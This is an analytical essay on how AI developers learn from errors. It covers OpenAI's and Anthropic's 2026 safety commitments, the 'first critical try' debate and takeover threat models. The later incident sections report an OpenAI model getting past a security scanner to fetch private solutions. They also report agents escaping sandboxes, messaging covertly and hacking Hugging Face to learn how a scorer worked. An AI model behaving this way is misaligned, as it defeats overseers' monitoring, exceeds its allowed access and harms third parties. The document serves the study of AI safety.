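Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided harms in a similar way in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Its researchers describe the usual method as releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems, and adding safeguards against the ones that occur. They accept this method for many risks, but they want precautions taken beforehand against harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. Like OpenAI, they assume that AI will not make large, sudden jumps, which would let them test safety methods on weaker systems first.

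Anthropic began with a firmer rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The scheme resembles the graded containment that the NIH once required for gene splicing. According to Semafor's *anthropic eases ai safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, if a model reached a certain threshold, Anthropic would stop training it unless the company could be certain that it would be safe.

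Anthropic dropped that pledge in the 2026 version, which allows more flexible responses. Semafor quotes a board member who wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive said it made little sense to commit to stopping alone while competitors raced ahead.

The executive's argument is partly right, since one company's restraint leaves the others' risks in place. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would harm everybody. The total risk is about 4.9 per cent, and if one company stops, it falls to about 3.9 per cent. That is only about one percentage point, but it is about a fifth of the total risk. Stopping alone would be pointless only if the other companies' risk rose by as much as the first company's fell, for example because they hired its staff and moved faster.

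### The statements of 30 November 2026

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman changed the emphasis of the company's argument. They proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

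In 2025 Brundage complained that OpenAI seemed to want proof of danger before it would slow down. The new proposal would instead require developers to prove safety before continuing. Altman gave part of the reason in an interview described in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, saying it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four.

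OpenAI suggests measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives a probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity over N pieces is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). For example, a model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

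Developers can use perplexity to compare very different models if they use the same text and none of the models has seen it in training. But perplexity mainly reflects pre-training, and post-training accounts for a growing share of recent progress. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a model that had become much better at hacking without getting better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

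News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published eight days earlier. He wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. OpenAI's statement accordingly makes monitoring the main test for the first threshold. Researchers can currently read the reasoning that many models write out while working on a problem. Brockman said in the same interview as Altman that reading this reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Developers that cannot see what their models are doing cannot learn from the models' errors, so this test would help to protect trial and error.

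The statement binds OpenAI to very little so far. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. Altman described the proposal as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. That is a serious promise, but nobody can hold the company to it without a way to tell when it is surrendering control.

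OpenAI's actions are better evidence of its intentions. It has published its perplexity scores even though competitors could use them, and in September 2026 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said the competitive disadvantage was real and gave this as a reason for shared standards. Constantin reports that the pause came after an AI agent had escaped from a training sandbox, so it was still a reaction to an error.

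Anthropic's announcement on the same day was closer to anticipation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from a different defence of building advanced AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea that developers are "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, and thinks the odds depend on how carefully companies build. He wants Anthropic to sell leading models partly because a successful and careful company can push others to copy its practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

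Amodei's reply to the arithmetic of ruin resembles the best one available to Wildavsky, that people can lower the risk as they go. It has the same weakness, because people have to guard against a failure nobody has seen. In the critical commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it cannot.

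*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic had still learned something from errors, including another company's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already called in September for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident, which had done little tangible damage, and argued that more capable systems behaving the same way could do far more damage. In terms of the hurricane experiments, he treated the incident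 as a disaster that almost happened.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects during the delay. Anthropic said it had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

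The same report gives a reason developers might need the time. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the speed, a company has half as long to learn from each step of a given size, and a six-week delay postpones about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that for 14 days after training each new model, the company will not use it for research into the next one's abilities. This gives staff time to find a fault before the model can pass it on to a successor it helps build, but they would miss a fault that takes longer to appear.

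Anthropic alone decides whether it has kept these commitments. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when pre-training begins. The waiting period exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides what counts as such work. Tech Trenches also says that the company's share prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. If so, the delay is more credible, because a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors, but part of the announcement had already been disclosed.

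How much the delay harmed Anthropic is also uncertain. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9 per cent that day. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Amodei's most far-reaching promise is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on the company's own beliefs, which will come partly from people whose work and wealth depend on continuing. The legislation he proposes would depend less on Anthropic's judgement. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that had passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, and a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would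 replace the company's own 14-day one. Until a legislature passes something like it, Anthropic can shorten or end its waiting period whenever it chooses.

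## The argument that the decisive AI failure can happen only once

Anthropic's waiting period and OpenAI's thresholds would give developers more time to learn from one model before they build the next. Some writers think more time will not be enough, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure that matters most. This is the main theoretical objection to iterative deployment.

### Risks that rule out trial and error

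The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. Car theft is a personal, endurable risk. Genocide is local but terminal, because its victims cannot recover even though the rest of humanity survives. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

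Bostrom classes the world wars and the great epidemics as endurable disasters, and thinks people learned to manage such dangers through trial and error. He argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. People have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before a disaster happens. They may find the danger hard to take seriously, because they have never seen such a disaster.

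Bostrom's first man-made example is the 1945 test of the first atomic bomb. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because people can act only on what they know. The scientists relied on calculation, much as an arresting-gear team looks up a setting before a landing, and they understood nuclear reactions well enough to trust the answer.

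Bostrom's conclusion follows almost directly from his definition, because nobody can learn from an error that ends humanity. The definition does not settle whether advanced AI is a risk of this kind, or how much people could learn from smaller errors beforehand. Bostrom's list included a badly programmed superintelligence, such as a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculator. He did not discuss what people might learn from weaker machines first.

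### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first occasion on which an AI system could cause irrecoverable catastrophe if it were unsafe. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has worked on the dangers of AI for more than two decades. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and the part about the first critical try can be set out in five premises:

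1. Developers will at some point run an AI that is able to kill everyone.
2. If that AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will kill everyone, and nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
3. Until then, developers can learn only from systems too weak to do this.
4. A powerful system in dangerous conditions differs so much from a weak one in safe conditions that methods which worked on the weak one will probably fail.
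5. Developers cannot take as long as they like, because other groups will soon be able to build the same thing.

Yudkowsky concludes that developers using anything like present methods will almost certainly fail on the first critical try. He and his colleague Nate Soares brought the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for governments to stop the race. In 2022 he had thought that even an agreement among all the powerful players would only delay the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software also stopped worldwide.

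The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Yudkowsky argues that a more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, so a problem may not appear until the system is dangerous, or may return after developers thought they had fixed it. His main example is a system that behaves well to deceive the people checking it. He writes that if we knew nothing else, we might guess that this problem would come about halfway through the order in which problems of superintelligence first appear. About half of the problems would then first appear after systems had begun to deceive their makers. The guess only reflects a lack of information, and the true share could be a tenth or nine tenths.

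He accepts that developers could try to produce later problems early, in a laboratory. They would have to predict every dangerous problem, create each one in a weak system, and find solutions that still worked in a strong one. The biologists Morone and Woodhouse describe did something similar when they tested the worst cases they could think of, but they experimented with the same kinds of microbe that laboratories went on to use.

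### How the cycle of correction breaks

*AGI Ruin* focuses on problems that first appear, or come back, when systems become powerful. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment theorist John Wentworth (2022) adds that developers may miss problems that weaker systems already have. He thinks humanity would probably survive if the usual cycle of trial and error worked for AI. So if AI does kill everyone, the cycle has probably failed, and people who want to prevent that should concentrate on cases where it fails.

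This argument is about where to direct effort and does not show that failure is likely. Someone who thought the cycle had a 95 per cent chance of working could accept the argument and spend all their time on the other 5 per cent. The claim that a working cycle leads to survival also assumes that the organization acts on what it learns. Analysts spotted the turbulence behind the Boeing 757 in time, but the regulator did not act.

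Wentworth mentions two well-known ways trial and error can fail. In a fast takeoff, AI abilities jump suddenly, and the system that makes the jump has to be right the first time. In deceptive misalignment, a system behaves well to hide its real aims from its makers. He considers other failures more robust because they require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

The simplest way trial and error can fail is that people hide problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon stop their programs from reporting errors, so the software fails silently. The executive sees fewer messages, but customers are no better off. The Navy, by contrast, praised people on its carriers who reported problems.

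He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training in which people rate the model's answers, has the same effect. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors a day and raters would notice 900 of them. If training removes those 900, the remaining 100 are all errors that people miss, so the developer no longer sees any that could warn it of a problem. This can happen without the model intending it, so even a weak model can have the problem.

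Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" for this reason, which seems too strong because developers have sources of information besides raters. OpenAI replayed incidents involving its long-running model to test a monitor, and a developer can keep some of its checks out of training so the model never learns to satisfy them. That preserves some warning signs, provided that staff resist training on those checks as soon as they find a problem.

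Wentworth considers the objection that organizations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and that humanity has survived anyway. He replies that it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. His argument therefore depends on the size of the worst failure, as Bostrom's does.

The cycle can also fail because nobody knows what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The AI succeeds, that person shares the plans, and the world has clean power. But nobody asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, and it can. Every test of the generator went well because none of them checked for that danger.

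Asking an AI what to worry about may not help. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder, a process that looks to him like a strange ritual with dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord does not know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and he could only find out by mixing explosives from a recipe he does not understand. He also has trouble choosing advisers, because people who lack expertise are bad at recognizing it in others.

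Some problems appear too slowly for a short laboratory test to catch. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people's brains over decades. The history supports his point less than he suggests, because workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in the 1920s and public-health scientists warned against selling it. People had an early sign of the danger, but it was different from the slow harm to the public that later mattered most.

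Wentworth takes his last kind of failure from Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RLHF. Someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many arguments and keep the ones that work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the society he wants, because nobody can tell from his vote whether he chose well. Trial and error makes people better at whatever they can measure quickly. Police who use it to reduce reported crime may end up discouraging people from reporting crimes. Wentworth concludes that alignment is harder than other engineering because working out what we want is part of the problem.

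All these failures make it harder to find an error quickly, and the last also affects what people count as an error. None of them requires a sudden catastrophe. In Christiano's scenario, systems that pursue easily measured goals gradually become better than people at steering society, and people may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

### Learning something and learning enough

According to the first-critical-try argument, people must succeed on the first critical try. Critics and supporters often misunderstand each other because this sounds like the claim that nothing people learn beforehand will help, which does not follow. A surgeon about to perform an operation for the first time may have only one chance to save the patient, but has learned a great deal from watching other surgeons.

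Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accuses Yudkowsky of moving back and forth between these claims. Christiano accepts the first and agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. But he expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments, for example by producing small-scale versions of the failures they fear. He sees the difficulty as mainly institutional. In most engineering, a failure such as a collapsed bridge forces the builders to solve the problem, but AI companies could fail to solve alignment and build the dangerous system anyway.

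*AGI Ruin* itself acknowledges that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems. Yudkowsky (2026) replies at length to critics in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), arguing that people can learn a great deal and still not learn enough.

One of his two examples from space is the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. Its designers had foreseen that it might need repairs, so they made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at Earth's relay. The lander could no longer receive corrections, including one for this mistake. A system for correcting errors can itself fail, and the Viking engineers had no backup for theirs.

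NASA's Mars Observer went silent in 1993 after an eleven-month flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes, tested the equipment on Earth and understood the physics almost perfectly, but nobody had tested the valve through eleven months without gravity. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space, and that they face a larger gap between test conditions and real ones.

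His third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. French commanders thought German troops would need at least three days to get through the Ardennes forest, enough time for France to respond. The Germans got through fast enough to win, and France could not go back to 1929 and extend the line. One reader objected that the line was meant to push any attack into Belgium and the Netherlands, so it did what its builders wanted. Others pointed out that French war games had suggested an attack through the Ardennes and that the high command dismissed the result. If so, France could have learned the lesson before the war from a simulation, which Weick recommended as a substitute for experience.

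These examples show that careful people can fail on a single attempt, but not how often they do. Yudkowsky chose three failures, just as the Berkeley group chose successes, and one of his three, Viking 1, was also a success. It was the first American craft to land on Mars, and it worked there for six years before human error disabled it. Another reader observed that Germany also had only one chance to win in 1940, and it won. Failure is more serious when nobody can try again, but the chance of success depends on how hard the task is and how well people have prepared.

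Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher whom Yudkowsky's defenders had accused of misreading him, replied under the essay. He agrees that at each level of ability there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so critical tries will happen. He thinks this chance depends heavily on the work people do with weaker systems, including alignment research, protecting society's defences and using AI to help with the research. How much that work helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Several others in the discussion also concluded that the two sides disagree about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. Yudkowsky expects little to carry over and thinks one important difference is probably enough for disaster. Neither he nor Marks gives a way to calculate the amount.

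### Whether there has to be a first critical try

Yudkowsky's first premise, that someone will run an AI able to kill everyone, is also open to dispute. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) begins with an everyday example of a critical try. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned, and would learn nothing from being wrong. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. Being unable to learn from a failure matters in proportion to how probable the failure is.

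Carlsmith adds that people sometimes succeed on the first try at difficult things, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. He thinks the serious worry about AI is that no rehearsal will be similar enough. This is separate from the claim that the attempt is critical, and it needs its own evidence.

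He also distinguishes uncertainty about the world from skill. If an experiment near a volcano has a 10 per cent chance of triggering an eruption, the experimenters' skill may make no difference, because the volcano will either erupt or not. Some AI risks may be similar. Training may produce deceptive systems by default, or it may hardly ever do so. If it hardly ever does, developers who never learned to prevent deception would survive, but they would still have taken an appalling risk, since they could not have known this beforehand.

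Carlsmith ties the first critical try to what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. He distinguishes four ways that AI systems could have one:

- A single AI could take over by itself.
- Several AIs could take over if they coordinated, and they are able to coordinate.
- Several AIs could disempower humanity without coordinating, if all of them grabbed power within a short period. A war might give many systems a reason to do so at once.
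- The same thing could happen over a longer period, with one system escaping in January and an unrelated one in July.

Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to prevent the first situation by keeping any single system from becoming too powerful relative to everyone else. The second is harder to avoid because the obvious defence against a superintelligent hacker is a superintelligence that protects the computers, and many such defenders may together be able to take over. He expects this to happen eventually if development continues unabated, though people might delay it by preventing AIs from communicating in ways nobody can monitor. The third situation is harder still, because cutting off communication does not prevent it. In the fourth, people have time to deal with January's escape before July's.

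This weakens the idea that everything depends on one moment. There might be several critical tries, and Carlsmith notes that people may not know when one is happening. A developer could also have a critical try without noticing that it was relying on anything. If a developer decides that a model is safe because the model cannot break out of its sandbox, safety depends on that judgement being right. OpenAI made that judgement before the tests that ended at Hugging Face. The judgement was wrong, and OpenAI survived the mistake because the model could not do much worse.

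Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that any of this is near. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread, and expect people to stay in control as AI spreads. They recommend building resilience over trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies. Their advice resembles Wildavsky's and is sound for harms that people survive, but it answers the first-critical-try argument only if they are right that AI will spread slowly. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals also does little to slow the AI companies, which use new models in their own research first.

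### Whether careful iteration could work

There is a large middle ground between the worlds Wentworth describes, where the cycle of correction either works or fails. Its success depends partly on how developers run it. A developer that waits for trouble in ordinary use may never see a rare deception, while one that trains small models to deceive and then tests whether its methods catch them may see a great deal. The cycle can also work for some problems and fail for others. Developers might learn to prevent reckless hacking this way but learn nothing useful about a model that pretends to share their aims.

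Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is a plan for this middle ground. Barriers along the gutters of a bowling lane help a beginner hit some pins despite poor aim. Likewise, the company would make it a top priority to build safeguards that let it notice a misaligned model and change course, even if it has not solved alignment. The plan works only if the safeguards can still catch the misaligned model, which, unlike a bowling ball, may look for a way around them.

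In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) tests Wentworth's argument on an imagined case in which a company has an AI with roughly the ability of a thousand very clever people working together. The AI has been trained, imperfectly, to be corrigible, meaning that it helps its overseers correct it and does not resist being shut down. Its overseers are extremely cautious. They can read its thoughts, control how many copies run and set traps to catch it misbehaving. Harms asks whether they could improve it step by step until it was fully corrigible.

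Harms thinks they would probably fail and that trying would be reckless, but denies that anyone can know this. A sudden jump in ability is possible but not certain, and watchful people might notice it. An AI that is mostly corrigible would look for its own faults and report them. The biggest difficulty is that nobody can define corrigibility exactly, so the overseers might steer the AI towards a mistaken version. Harms reduces Wentworth's five problems to three and guesses that sudden jumps have a 25 per cent chance of causing doom, deception 50 per cent and confusion about the goal 70 per cent. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent.

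Harms offers this figure as thinking out loud, and it is sensitive to its assumptions. The three dangers are unlikely to be independent, because an organization careless enough to miss one would probably miss the others. If they overlapped completely, the chance of success would be 30 per cent. Nobody should want to run an experiment at either of these odds. But even the lower figure, if reasonable, is enough to rebut the claim that the method is knowably hopeless.

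Wentworth objected to the claim that the AI would search its own mind for faults. Training can reward only what the AI produces, so it would reward text that sounds like the result of an honest search, and faking that text may be easier than doing the search. He added that when people measure a substitute for something they cannot observe directly, they are usually not measuring what they think they are.

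Harms compared this with teaching algebra. A student who answers one question correctly might be cheating, but a teacher can set harder questions, watch for devices, leave the room and ask for an essay. At some point the teacher can reasonably say that the student knows algebra. The comparison works better for abilities than for motives, as another voice in Harms's dialogue points out. Experiments can sometimes reveal a motive. For example, people can test whether a beaver builds dams to stop the sound of running water by playing the sound through a speaker and seeing whether it builds there. But the beaver does not know about the experiment, whereas some AI models can recognize a test.

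### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

Much of this disagreement goes back to an older one over how abrupt AI progress will be. The economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky, and MIRI published their exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively. In its case for iterative deployment, OpenAI takes the view that progress is continuous. Smooth progress would not guarantee that learning from weaker models is safe, nor would a jump necessarily make it useless.

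Suppose a system would gain something worth 1 to it by seizing control, and would lose something worth 9 if it tried and failed, because its operators would shut it down. If p is its chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 9, which means p must be above 90 per cent. As developers build stronger models, p may rise only a few percentage points at a time, but behaviour would change suddenly. Every model below 90 per cent would behave perfectly, and the first one above it would attack. Yudkowsky makes the same point with money, arguing that lending somebody ten dollars cannot show you whether to trust them with a billion.

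Real systems would not calculate so precisely, which gives developers some hope. Marks wrote in 2022 that systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. If one model in ten overrated its chances enough to try too early, the chance of at least one premature attempt among twenty models would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Such an attempt would give developers a serious warning while they could still recover. They might waste it by training the model until the behaviour no longer showed, which is the mistake Wentworth describes.

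Gradual change helps only if people can correct their course faster than things go wrong. German battalions crossed into France one after another over hours and days, but France would have needed years to build a new line of forts. If a developer needs a year to understand a new kind of fault and releases a new model every three months, it will release four models with that fault before understanding it, however small the change between models.

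Progress may also be smooth for years and then become abrupt. MIRI's *The Problem* claims that systems with human-level generality are likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI progress does not stop at the human level. One comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a similar path, in which AI improves gradually and predictably until a system can do research by itself, then jumps unless somebody interrupts it. In that case, a company could have correctly expected continuity for every model it had released and still be wrong about the next one. Commenters on *The Problem* also discussed whether three years with near-human systems would change its conclusion. That period would help only if people used the extra time well.

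A jump, however, would not make everything people had learned useless. Some lessons, such as those about barriers and organizations, depend little on how clever the model is. A developer that has learned to close an unnecessary network connection, let junior staff stop a run or protect its weights from thieves can still use those lessons. These lessons lose value once a system can defeat barriers by methods nobody anticipated, including persuading the people who guard them. Lessons about a model's motives are less likely to hold, because a more capable model has new options and its motives may lead it to act differently. Even France's experience in the First World War was partly useful in 1940, since strong fortifications discouraged a direct attack.

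### What evidence could settle

Some of the five premises are much easier to test than others. People can check whether weaker systems show problems early, and can measure how well fixes last from one generation of models to the next by recording which faults come back. If fixes often failed, that would support Yudkowsky, but even fixes that usually lasted would strengthen the case for iteration only slightly. If ten successive models each kept their predecessor's fix, that would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a failure rate above about 26 per cent per generation, and that limit would apply to the next generation only if the step to it resembled the earlier ones.

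A test of a model's motives can also fail to distinguish good aims from bad ones. Suppose a model with good aims would pass 99 per cent of the time, and so would a model with bad aims that recognized the test. The developer then learns nothing from a pass about which model it has. A failed test would still be informative, as would looking inside the model, if researchers could do that reliably. This is one reason both sides can watch the same well-behaved models and see no reason to change their minds.

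The first premise, that one AI could take over, depends partly on what people do. Governments and companies can make it less likely to come true by keeping power spread out and strengthening defences, and they can observe whether they are succeeding. The fifth premise, about competitors, also depends partly on people's choices, since a treaty or a law could change the deadline.

The claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone cannot be tested by building one, so people have to argue about it from theory and from weaker systems. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, thinks it is intrinsically difficult to give strong evidence on either side, and suggests that people therefore fall back on prior beliefs, self-interest and group loyalty. Bostrom's scientists could calculate whether the air would burn, but nobody has a comparable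 calculation for AI. If Yudkowsky is right, anyone who insists on seeing the danger demonstrated first would get that evidence too late to use it.

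## Incidents in which AI developers learned from errors

Nobody can learn what a first critical try would be like by waiting for one, but AI developers have survived many smaller errors and published accounts of some of them. Those accounts usually show how soon someone noticed the error, whom it harmed, what kept the harm small and what the developer changed. Some also show whether a similar failure followed.

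### Errors that came to light through use

OpenAI first let outside developers and researchers use GPT-3, a model that writes text, in June 2020. The company had worried for some time about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, so it designed its rules and detection system largely to catch that kind of misuse. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), its staff later stopped hundreds of people and groups who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

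OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could write at once because past influence operations had involved people writing long pieces. A pilot study of longer texts suggested that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger. It could hardly have learned this from laboratory tests, which did not include people trying to sell medicines with the model.

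The harm stayed limited partly because GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's own computers, where the company could cap each customer's use and shut out offenders. OpenAI wrote new policies and built software to recognize several kinds of forbidden text, but misuse continued. In its 2022 account, OpenAI admits that it acted more slowly where it had no clear policy. The account gives no dates for individual cases, and the hundreds of offenders are only the ones the company caught.

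On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter people. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article that cites Bloomberg, ChatGPT celebrated the hunger pangs of a person pretending to have an eating disorder when asked to.

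Users noticed over the weekend that ChatGPT had become sycophantic and posted screenshots of it applauding dangerous decisions, according to BusinessGhana's *Why ChatGPT became too sycophantic*. Altman acknowledged the problem on Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The company admitted, in a passage quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no deployment evaluation that tracked it.

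OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because it ran the model itself, but it could not undo anything people had already done on ChatGPT's advice. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch and concluded that behaviour problems deserve the same testing as other safety risks. It made these promises soon after the update, before anyone could know whether they would work.

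The conditions were close to those in which Trager thought iterative deployment works best. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o by early May, so each one changed a model that people already knew well. Millions of people could also see the fault in the answers they read.

### The model that OpenAI paused and restored

The long-running model that submitted its contest entry to GitHub had far fewer users, since OpenAI had given access only to a limited number of staff. In another failure, which OpenAI found especially instructive, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked the attempt, and the model found a way past the scanner. It stated openly what it was doing, both in comments to the user and in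 its written reasoning.

OpenAI learned that a safeguard that approves or refuses single actions can miss where a long series of them is heading, because each step may look acceptable. It paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. After finding that the model tended to forget its instructions during long sessions, OpenAI trained it to remember them. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it.

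Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones, and staff judged the misses to be minor. In one miss, the model explored other computers that its user was running and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

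On that same day, OpenAI's security staff established that some of its other agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of errors in training. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In much of this training, the models' agents (copies of a model that use tools to carry out tasks) should have had no access to the internet or to one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for others on an internal server on 12 May, and an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. Agents went on to use the internal server as a message board.

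Staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and accessing the internet, which was forbidden. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to the board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff accidentally wiped the board when they rebuilt the server, because those in charge of the repair did not know how much the agents had been using the board to work together. OpenAI's timeline lists the server as rebuilt on 8 July, and shows that agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet that same day.

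OpenAI then ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

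Within hours the agents found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But their written reasoning showed that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they got the answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. Later they entered OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI said none of its customers' data was affected.

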